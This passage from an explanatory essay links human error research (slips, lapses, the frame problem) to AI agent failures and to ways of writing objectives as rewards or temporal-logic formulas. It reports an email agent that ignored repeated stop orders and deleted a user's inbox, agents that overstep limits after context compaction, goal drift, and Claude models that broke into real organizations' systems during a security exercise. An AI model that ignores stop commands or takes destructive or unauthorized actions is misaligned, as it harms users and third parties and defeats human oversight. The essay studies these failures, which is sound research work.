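James Reason, a British psychologist who supplied many of Norman's examples, later proposed the division that safety engineers now commonly use. It's easiest to see with someone clearing a full disk:

- A *slip* is a failure of execution, usually through inattention. The person means to delete one folder and clicks on the one next to it.
- A *lapse* is a failure of memory. The person means to make a backup first and forgets.
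- A *mistake* is a failure of planning. The person deletes exactly what they meant to, wrongly believing that another drive holds copies.
- A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule. The person knows that the company requires a backup and skips it to get home earlier, without wanting to lose anything.

Norman had counted forgotten intentions as slips, so the two schemes don't match exactly. Reason divided mistakes further, using the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's levels of behavior. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* describes these as highly automated skill, the application of stored rules, and reasoning from knowledge. Someone can make a mistake by applying a familiar rule where it doesn't fit, or by reasoning badly about a situation that no rule covers. By this standard, the coding agent's error looks more like a mistake than a slip.

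The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Moving two buttons apart helps with slips and a checklist helps with lapses, but neither does much for a person whose plan is wrong. Training may help that person, but not someone who commits a violation, because they already know the rule. Reason also argued in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that the situation does at least as much as the person's state of mind to trigger an error.

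### Competing routines and a supervisor

Norman's theory left open how the mind chooses when several schemas are active at once. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, proposed a mechanism with two levels. It works roughly like this:

1. A high-level schema, such as driving home, activates the schemas for its parts, such as steering, braking and turning.
2. Each active schema has an activation value. The value rises when the surroundings match the schema's trigger conditions, and motivation can raise it too.
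3. Schemas that need the same hand, or otherwise conflict, push each other's values down. Norman and Shallice call this competition *contention scheduling*.
4. A schema takes control once its value passes a threshold. It keeps control until it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs, or is actively switched off.
5. A *supervisory attentional system* watches over all this. It can raise or lower activation values, but it can't select an action directly.

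Norman's example was a driver who wants to stop at the fish store, which lies just off the usual route home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.6. At the junction, the turn for home has a value of 0.7 and the turn for the fish store only 0.5. Attention adds 0.3 to the turn for the fish store, raising it to 0.8, so the driver takes it. If the driver gets absorbed in a conversation, the extra 0.3 disappears, and the driver follows the usual route and ends up, in Norman's words, "home, fishless".

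On this account, most routine behavior needs no supervision. Norman and Shallice listed five situations that need it: planning or making decisions, dealing with something that has gone wrong, doing something new or poorly learned, doing something dangerous or technically difficult, and overcoming a strong habit or temptation. In an example of the last, one of the two psychologists had resolved not to take another bite of a rich cake, but his attention lapsed briefly and he ate the rest.

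Norman and Shallice's best evidence came from people with frontal lobe damage. In one test, patients sort cards by a rule such as color, and then the rule changes. Frontal patients tend to keep using the old rule even when the experimenter tells them they are wrong. Yet they are also unusually easy to distract. Norman and Shallice explain both problems by the loss of a supervisor. Without it, a single dominant schema stays in control, but when several schemas are about equally active, any small event can change which one is in control. The explanation is neat, but they fitted it to existing findings. They also left the strength of the inhibition between schemas unspecified, which makes the theory harder to refute.

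### Two ways to simulate making coffee

In 2000 Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice turned contention scheduling into a computer program that makes instant coffee. They built in by hand a hierarchy of schemas, in which preparing coffee includes adding sugar, which includes picking up the packet, tearing it open and pouring. The schemas compete as in the 1980 theory, and so do representations of the objects on the table. The program made coffee in a sensible order. When they disturbed the flow of activation, it left out steps, did them in the wrong order and used the wrong objects, much like patients whose brain damage disrupts everyday tasks.

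In 2004, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut got similar errors from a program with no schemas. They used a recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal state back to itself at every step. It received a description of what was in view and in the hand, and produced the next action. They trained it on sequences for making coffee and tea. A little random noise in the internal state caused slips, mostly where one subtask ended and another began. For example, the network might add cream to tea, which it had only done with coffee. More noise made its behavior disorganized, like that of patients.

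Researchers disagree about whether schemas and goals cause behavior or merely describe it. Botvinick and Plaut argued that a fixed hierarchy works badly when the details of a subtask depend on the wider task, as when a waiter puts different amounts of sugar in different customers' coffee. Their network could learn such dependencies from examples. In 2006 Cooper and Shallice replied that the network was too closely tied to the sequences it was trained on. A person who can't find the sugar bowl will use a packet because both serve the same goal, and Cooper and Shallice argued that this flexibility requires explicit goals. This seems a strong point about behavior in general, but it is weaker for pure routine, which is what Botvinick and Plaut had set out to explain.

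### Forgetting the last step

People commonly forget a step that remains after they have achieved their goal. They take their cash and leave the card in the machine, or take their photocopies and leave the original on the glass. Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair named this the *post-completion error* and reproduced it in the laboratory in 1997. They taught participants to operate the weapons of a simulated spaceship. The goal was to destroy the enemy ship, but participants still had to switch off the tracking system afterward. Some also had to keep track of spoken letters, which loaded their working memory.

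Participants in Byrne and Bovair's experiment forgot the final step of a task more often when their working memory was under load, particularly if their working memory capacity was small. Byrne and Bovair proposed that an active goal helps people remember its remaining steps. Once the goal is met, that help ends, and people whose memory is busy forget any steps that are left. Many cash machines now return the card before dispensing the money, so people take the card, the step they easily forget, before they reach their goal.

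The construction robot leaves its steamroller on the highway after filling a pothole because nobody told it to clear the road. It hasn't forgotten a step, though its error looks like that of a person who has.

### Summer Yue's inbox

A case from February 2026 looks much more like a human lapse. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before giving it her real one.

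Willison (2026) reproduced posts by Yue, who had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". But her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a session nears that limit, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Yue said her instruction was lost in the process.

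The agent then began to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. In the screenshot Willison describes, Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop and do nothing, and finally, in capitals, to stop. The agent carried on, with a note in its commands to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she rushed to the computer it was running on, she said, "like I was defusing a bomb". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she killed the processes by hand. Yue, who called the episode a "rookie mistake", asked the agent about it afterward. It replied that she had a right to be upset and added her rule to a file that survives compaction.

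The diagnosis is Yue's own, and parts of the story are uncertain. Another user suggested that leftover instructions to be proactive had caused the problem. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something. Accounts also differ on the damage. Kate Crawford, a researcher who discussed the case on stage at a trade fair, said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only an attempt to delete emails. A lost instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop, since those came after the deleting had begun.

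### Measuring lost instructions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation with a simulated mailbox and gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model. Before compaction, the agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100. The summary kept the user's rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of "continue", so they are not 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

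When the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. Forgetting can't fully explain those deletions, because the rule was in the agent's context.

Wang and colleagues then planted 15 such rules in long records of chat, tool use and research. On average, the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them. A separate program that picked out the user's rules and attached them to the summary kept more than 90%.

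Shortening the context does not seem harmful in itself. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped the limits on their actions in 87% of cases when their compacted history left those limits out, but in 0% of cases when they had the full history or a compacted history that kept the limits.

More capable models also lose rules during compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no deriving the new program from the old one. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This test used only two programs, but the researchers found a similar pattern in real sessions with users. In those sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around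 six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

Compacting the context earlier or later made little difference to task scores for models with large context windows. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover its progress by re-reading its files, but a rule the user typed once may exist nowhere else.

The person at the refrigerator knows there was something to remember, but an agent working from a compacted summary may not, because the summary can seem complete. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it.

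### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also stray from its instructions while they are still in view. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The final goal was to minimize carbon emissions, but the agent had to maximize profits for a while before returning to it. They scored drift by comparing each run with one that had no profit phase. If the agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks without the profit phase and 60% after it, the drift was 0.2.

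Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments) of profit-seeking, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents drifted more through inaction than through action. They often bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong old ones, although they had been instructed to.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift grew with the number of such responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behavior, though most supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

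Newer models resist goal drift better, but not in every setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested 2025 models with 30 rounds of messages urging them to abandon their goal, and found almost no drift. But when the same models took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the stock-trading tests. Others could often state the correct goal but still kept the old stocks. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact ranking matters less than the finding that a model can resist direct pressure and still continue another model's drift.

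### Similar errors, different causes

This drift resembles a capture error, or the behavior of patients who keep sorting cards by the old rule, but similar errors need not share a cause. People's capture errors come from habits built up through repeated practice, while Menon and colleagues' models picked up theirs from a transcript of what a different model had done. Even in people, the errors alone can't settle how the mind works, because the two coffee programs, one with a hierarchy of schemas and the other a network without one, can both produce human-looking slips. Similar errors can therefore hardly show that a language model works the way a human mind does.

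Reason's categories are still useful for describing what happened and deciding where to look. Classifying the loss of Yue's rule as a lapse directs attention to the system's memory, where Wang and colleagues found a remedy. The label is much less informative about the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails despite a fresh reminder. Those might be slips or something closer to violations, and telling them apart would require testing what the agent intended.

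In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), the psychologist Mark Muraven proposes an agent that copies how people regulate themselves. He starts from the observation that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. His agent would have a few broad goals, comparable to competence and social connection in humans, and would work out more concrete goals beneath them. The broad goals would conflict, so none could dominate for long. Something like emotion would track how quickly the agent was progressing toward each. The agent would also get tired of a goal. The longer it suppressed the others, the weaker the suppression would become, until it switched.

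Having several goals could well help. An agent with the goals of freeing disk space and preserving the user's work has a reason to make a backup. But the proposal assumes that human self-regulation mostly works, and the evidence for fatigue, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, has weakened. A 2016 joint study by 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, found an effect close to zero. Designers could still build fatigue into a machine, but they would have less reason to think that fatigue keeps people balanced.

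Fatigue could also make an agent less safe by weakening its restraint. Waiting for Yue's approval meant holding back from deleting files, and a tired agent would be more likely to stop waiting. Muraven expected competition between goals to correct a badly specified one in the long run, but an agent could delete files for an hour before it got tired and turned to something else.

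## Predicting what an action will change

The coding agent that wiped a live project correctly targeted an old copy but was wrong about what its script would delete. An agent can't choose safely unless it can predict what each option would change and what it would leave alone. Copying old drafts to tape and then deleting them from the disk is safe only if the deletion doesn't affect the tape. Penalties for side effects and filters that check actions in advance both depend on such predictions, so any errors in the predictions carry over to them.

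### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to express common-sense reasoning in logic. In one example, a person looks up a phone number and then makes a call. McCarthy and Hayes could not prove that the plan would work until they added a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called this the *frame problem*, the difficulty of describing what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged.

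They worked in the *situation calculus*, a logical notation for a changing world. A *fluent* is a fact that can change, such as whether a file exists. The term do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. An *effect axiom* states what an action changes, for example that a file no longer exists after the agent deletes it. But this axiom implies nothing about other files or the tape. To conclude that the tape is unaffected, the program needs a *frame axiom*, a separate statement that deleting a file leaves the tape as it was.

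An agent with 20 actions and 50 changeable facts can need a statement for every pair of action and fact, or 1,000 in total. If each action changes two facts, 40 of these statements describe changes and the other 960 are frame axioms, which describe facts that stay the same. *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) doubles the worst-case count to 2,000, because a fact that stays true and a fact that stays false need separate frame axioms. Somebody has to write all these statements without forgetting any, and the program has to search through them whenever it plans.

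### One axiom per fact

Ray Reiter published a much shorter solution in 1991. For each fact, the designer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and assumes that the lists are complete. Here is the result for whether a file *f* exists:

exists(*f*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = create(*f*) ∨ ( exists(*f*, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ delete(*f*) )

In words, the file exists after an action exactly if the action created it, or if it existed before and the action did not delete it. Reiter called this a *successor state axiom*. Because *a* stands for any action at all, the one line also covers copying to tape, renaming another file and everything else that has no effect on *f*. The general form, for any fact *F*, is

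*F* after *a* ↔ (*a* makes *F* true) ∨ ( *F* before *a* ∧ ¬(*a* makes *F* false) )

where ¬ means "not". Fifty facts need 50 of these axioms. Reiter's method also uses one axiom per action to state when the action is possible, which brings the total to 70. (This leaves out some routine axioms saying that differently named actions are different.)

The saving depends on the lists being complete. Formatting the disk is neither creating *f* nor deleting *f*, so a program with the axiom above could prove that the file survives formatting. Soutchanski also notes that the basic method covers only actions that happen one at a time, take no time, and have no uncertain outcomes or hidden indirect effects.

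### Endless conditions and indirect effects

The *qualification problem* is that an action usually depends on more conditions than anyone can list. McCarthy and Hayes noted that the phone call would fail if someone had torn out the page, the caller were blind, the phone company had printed the wrong number, or the system were out of order, and that they could keep adding to the list. The softbot's backup similarly needs a working drive, enough tape, and much else. Reiter's approach ignores "minor" qualifications, which is reasonable for most purposes, but a minor fault that spoils the backup becomes serious when the next step is to delete the originals.

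The *ramification problem* concerns indirect effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan describes a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. If a spoon is resting in the cup, the spoon moves too, although the robot did nothing to it directly. Similarly, emptying the old copy also emptied the folders that the directory junctions pointed to. Successor state axioms can represent such effects, but only if the designer has thought of them.

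### The gun that unloads itself

Many researchers had hoped to avoid listing everything each action leaves unchanged by using a general rule that facts persist unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion, so they developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In McCarthy's version, a program considers only the courses of events that minimize exceptions to the rule.

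Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found a simple case where this goes wrong. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. Two courses of events fit the axioms:

| | While waiting | After the shot | Fact that fails to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The gun stays loaded | The person is dead | The person is alive |
| Unintended | The gun becomes unloaded | The person is alive | The gun is loaded |

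Both sequences of events have one exception, so the logic doesn't favor the sensible one, and it doesn't imply that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, showed that other nonmonotonic logics fail in the same way, and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem. Reiter's method avoids the problem because it lists the actions that unload a gun, and waiting isn't one of them.

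Shanahan considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, doubted this, arguing that a solution should have produced the thinking machines that the problem had supposedly held back. That argument is weaker now that AI agents have become very capable. But their developers mostly built them without this kind of logic, so their success is no evidence that the logical solutions were adequate.

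### Finding what is relevant

Philosophers asked instead how an agent can tell which facts to consider at all. Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot called R1, whose spare battery was in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb were on the same wagon. R1 pulled the wagon out of the room to save the battery. It had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but did not work out that the bomb would come along.

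The designers then built R1D1, which checked the implications of its actions. It had just proved that pulling out the wagon would not change the color of the walls, and was working on another irrelevant proof, when the bomb went off. So they decided to teach it to ignore irrelevant implications. But a robot that checks every implication for relevance will also run out of time. And as Gryz points out, relevance depends on the circumstances. If the battery were on the floor, it would not matter that the bomb was on the wagon. If the air outside were cold enough to disable the bomb, the temperature would matter.

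Jerry Fodor argued that there is no way to decide in advance what is relevant because, as in science, anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast search doesn't solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realize that they are worth looking up.

Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Shanahan replies that a short formula can describe this change, but grants that someone still has to explain why fridgeons don't belong in a sensible description of the world. Gryz thinks this is the relevance problem again. The positions of particles change constantly, and people ignore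 these changes because they don't affect everyday plans.

Hubert Dreyfus objected to the whole approach of applying rules to a store of facts. He argued that a program must recognize the context to pick out the relevant features, but recognizing the context requires picking out relevant features, which requires a broader context, and so on. He thought people avoid this regress because they rely on skills and on having a body, and that the frame problem results from a mistaken theory of intelligence.

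Drew McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too. Most programs update the facts an action obviously changes and leave the rest alone. Fodor answered that human limits explain why there must be a boundary somewhere, but not where to put it. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested that no single process has to find it. In their proposal, many specialized processes work in parallel, and a shared workspace brings together their relevant contributions.

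McDermott's reply is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot be intelligent without solving the relevance problem. It is less reassuring about safety, because R1 in effect followed the sleeping dog strategy when it assumed that the bomb would stay where it was.

### Learning to predict

Current agents mostly learn from data to predict the effects of their actions. A *world model* in this sense estimates the probability of the next observation given the present state and an action, written *P*(*o*′ | *s*, *a*). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many kinds of system, from video generators to learned simulators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

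The relevance problem arises in practice here because the state of a real computer is often too large to fit in a language model's prompt, so something has to select what goes in. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) warns that a fixed selection can leave out the evidence that determines what happens next and include a lot that doesn't matter. For example, a list of folders that didn't mark the junctions would have hidden the most important fact about the coding agent's disk.

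In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) found that language models' errors in reasoning about actions closely match the frame, ramification and qualification problems. Some of their questions came from *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), which asks about sequences of up to 19 actions. Wu and Liu had the model write out the whole state after each action instead of answering all at once. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 74% to 95% on questions about tracking the state of a depot with trucks and crates, but lowered it from 80% to 53% on similar questions about moving around a grid. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the prompts stated the preconditions and effects of every action.

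More recent work uses real command-line tasks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) looked at the steps where a model's reasoning explicitly predicted what would happen next. Training the model to predict its environment raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%, which still left about one in five wrong. An agent that sees the result of each command can often recover from a wrong prediction, but not if the command destroyed the only copy of a file.

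*Qwen-AgentWorld* credits the model's better performance on tasks to its better predictions. An experiment by Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, gives reason to doubt such explanations. They trained a small language model on household tasks in a text game, rewarding it when its prediction resembled what happened next. For comparison, they trained a second version to predict outcomes taken from unrelated steps, and a third with rewards decided by a coin flip. These are the results when the game supplied a list of permitted actions:

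| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True outcomes | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Unrelated outcomes | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin flips | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The version trained on unrelated outcomes predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Without the list of actions, it also succeeded more often than the version trained on true outcomes, by 15% to 9%. Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions compared more actions before choosing and repeated themselves less, which may account for much of the improvement. Larger models may well behave differently, but the result suggests that success at a task is weak evidence that an agent can predict what else its actions will do.

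### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs close to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. This is possible because an agent that reliably picks the better route to each of many goals reveals which outcomes it expects.

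The guarantee gets stronger as the goals require more planning. If the agent can achieve every goal of depth *n*, where depth measures how far ahead it has to reason, the bound on the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The original proof assumed that the agent can observe the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of it, and to less general agents.

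The experiment by Che and colleagues is compatible with the theorem because its agents failed most single attempts at a narrow range of tasks, so they were far from the kind of agent the theorem describes. For safety, the important condition is that the agent's goals are diverse. If none of them depend on what else a deletion removes, the agent could do well at all of them without learning to predict it.

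### When the premise is false

Even an accurate model gives wrong predictions if it starts from a false description of the situation. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models doing security exercises were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real organizations' systems. None of their instructions specified which systems were off limits.

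A false premise of this kind can have the same effect as the wrong probability in the disk example. An agent that is certain it can't hurt anyone real has no reason to hold back, even if it gives harm the right weight. Anthropic gave roughly this explanation in its first report, in July. In September it revised that view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

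The most worrying evidence came from Claude Mythos 5, which tended to treat realistic details as proof of a very elaborate simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

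A trusted premise deserves some weight, but evidence should be able to overturn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees four independent signs that are each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that it is on the real internet rise from 1:99 to 256:99, a probability of about 72%. The signs would count for less if one good simulation could produce them all, but then the agent should look for a test that distinguishes the two possibilities. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

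A mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model now mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live and on the public internet reliably stopped the model from carrying out the plan by its original route.

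Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real but concluded it was a full replica. It eventually realized its mistake and stopped, although in most replays it carried on.

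In a simulated version of the exercise, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this result because, before taking those actions, the models said they were in a simulation, and this time they were right.

A specification can depend less on such a premise if it lists which systems the agent may touch, whether or not they are simulated. Anthropic added a reminder of this kind to the replays. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of them when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

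## Writing the objective

An agent that correctly predicts every effect of its actions can still do damage if its objective leaves out something the person cares about. The objective must be in a form the agent can use, usually a goal condition, a reward function or a temporal logic formula. These forms differ in what they can express.

### Three ways to state a task

A *goal condition* is a test that a state either passes or fails, such as "disk use is below 90%". It is easy to write and check, but it treats all failures alike. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire counts as no worse than staying at the start forever.

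A reward function can make that distinction by giving, say, 1 for the goal, −1 for the fire and 0 for everything else. According to the *reward hypothesis*, a common assumption in reinforcement learning, maximizing the expected total of such numbers captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. But the numbers are hard to choose, and few people could say how many points an agent should lose for scuffing a wall.

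A formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a whole course of events, which either satisfies the formula or violates it. Computer scientists first used LTL to verify that systems behave correctly. It combines statements that are true or false at each step, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" and four operators for time:

- X *p*: *p* is true at the next step
- F *p*: *p* is true eventually
- G *p*: *p* is always true
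- *p* U *q*: *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, which must happen at some point

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the task of balancing a pole on a cart as G up, and the task of swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there as F G up. A formula can also combine a goal with a prohibition. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) has an agent cross a grid under the formula G(¬bomb) ∧ F(goal), which requires it never to step on a bomb and eventually to reach the goal.

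In that formula, G(¬bomb) is a *safety formula*, which *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as one whose every violation shows up within a finite number of steps. A monitor can detect the violation when the agent steps on the bomb, but it can never detect a violation of F(goal) from the agent's steps so far, because the agent might still reach the goal.

### The backup rule written twice

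The rule "never delete a file that has no backup" looks like this in LTL, for a file *f*:

G( delete(*f*) → backup(*f*) )

In words, whenever the agent deletes *f*, a backup of *f* exists. As a reward penalty, the same rule is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = −*c* if *a* deletes *f* and *f* has no backup in state *s*, and 0 otherwise

which the designer adds to the other rewards. Both versions depend on the labels "delete" and "backup". If formatting the disk doesn't count as deleting, neither version forbids it. If a backup doesn't count as a file in its own right, the agent may copy *f*, delete the original and then delete the copy.

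An agent with a linear temporal logic (LTL) objective tries to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula, whereas an agent with a penalty for violations weighs that penalty against everything else in its objective.

| | LTL formula | Penalty of *c* |
|---|---|---|
| A large benefit from breaking the rule | Can't make up for it | Can outweigh the penalty |
| A second violation | Makes no difference | Costs another *c* |
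| A violation in the distant future | Counts in full | Counts for less because of discounting |

In the disk example, deleting at once is worth 10 and backing up first is worth 6, so any penalty above 4 makes the agent back up. But if the disk is about to fill up and deleting at once becomes worth 100, a penalty of 50 is too small. Discounting weakens the penalty further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 incurred 200 steps from now counts as about 6.7 today, so the agent would take an action worth 10 now even if it made the violation unavoidable later.

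An agent can satisfy the formula by doing nothing, so the designer has to add a goal such as F(disk use below 90%), which doesn't favor finishing today over finishing next year. If one formula covers all the files, a single violation makes it permanently false, and the agent then has no reason to protect the remaining files. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula can also be absurdly cautious and, for example, check every backup a hundred times. Designers can reduce this caution by requiring only a minimum probability, such as 99.9%.

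A penalty suits things people are willing to trade, such as time or electricity. A formula is better for anything they won't trade. Designers can also track a cost separately from the reward and set a limit on it.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Abel and colleagues proved that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step, can't express every task. The backup problem provides a small example. Suppose an agent backs up the photos and then the documents, each to drive A or drive B. The user doesn't mind which drive it uses, as long as everything ends up on the same one. The state doesn't record where the photos went. Writing AB for "photos to A, documents to B", the total scores must satisfy

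score(AA) + score(BB) = score(AB) + score(BA)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two tidy plans score 10 each, the two untidy plans add up to 20, so at least one of them scores 10 or more. No choice of rewards can put both tidy plans above both untidy ones. Abel and colleagues' own example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

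"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of *trajectories*, or step-by-step histories. For each, it shows that some tasks in some environments have no matching reward. The proof assumes a finite environment, policies that don't choose at random, and a fixed description of the state. If the task is to keep all the photos on one drive, and the state recorded which drive holds them, a reward for using that drive again would solve the problem. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to check what the state leaves out, rather than a reason to reject numerical rewards.

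Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random tasks in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every batch, some tasks had no matching reward, and the number of such tasks rose when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also found that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, which matters for an agent that works on many different computers.

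*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later identified the conditions under which three kinds of task are expressible: tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Keep it possible to undo your changes" would be a modal task.

Lack of memory also causes trouble when designers translate LTL into rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the car tries to maximize its average reward per step over an endless drive, a single visit has no effect on that average, so a car that never visits the station does as well as one that visits once. The effect of a one-time penalty also shrinks to zero. A loss of 50 points lowers the average by 0.00005 over a million steps, and by less over a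 longer run.

The solution is a *reward machine*, a reward function with its own small memory. For the backup rule, it needs only two states. The reward is 1 per step until the agent first breaks the rule and 0 from then on, so the expected long-run average reward equals the probability that the agent never breaks the rule. The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every LTL formula, even if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. In general, no such translation into discounted rewards exists.

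### Rules that no amount of practice guarantees

An agent may be unable to learn how to satisfy a formula even when the formula is clear. Yang and colleagues proved that a learner can guarantee it will probably have a near-best policy after a limited number of trials, whatever the environment, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. "No violation in the next 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "no violation ever" does not.

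The reason is that rare events can be decisive in the long run. Suppose an agent has to choose between two cleanup commands and use one of them forever. One is harmless. The other deletes a file without a backup with probability *p* each time it runs, so it will break the rule sooner or later. In *N* trials, the agent sees a violation with probability at most

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose an agent must choose between two commands, one that never causes a violation and one that causes a violation with probability *p* each time it runs. If *p* is one in a million and the agent tries the faulty command 1,000 times, it has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a violation. If it sees none, it must guess. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, it needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*) trials. For δ = 5%, that is about 2,300 trials if *p* is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million.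 Since the agent doesn't know *p*, it can't know when it has run enough trials. A limit of 1,000 runs removes the difficulty, because a command with a one-in-a-million fault will probably complete them without a violation, so choosing it matters little.

A learner can do better if it knows in advance how small the relevant probabilities can be. It can also accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns in stages how to reach a target. From some stage on, it produces only optimal policies. This guarantee is less reassuring for the backup rule, because it doesn't limit how many files the agent deletes before that stage.

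### Improving the wrong number

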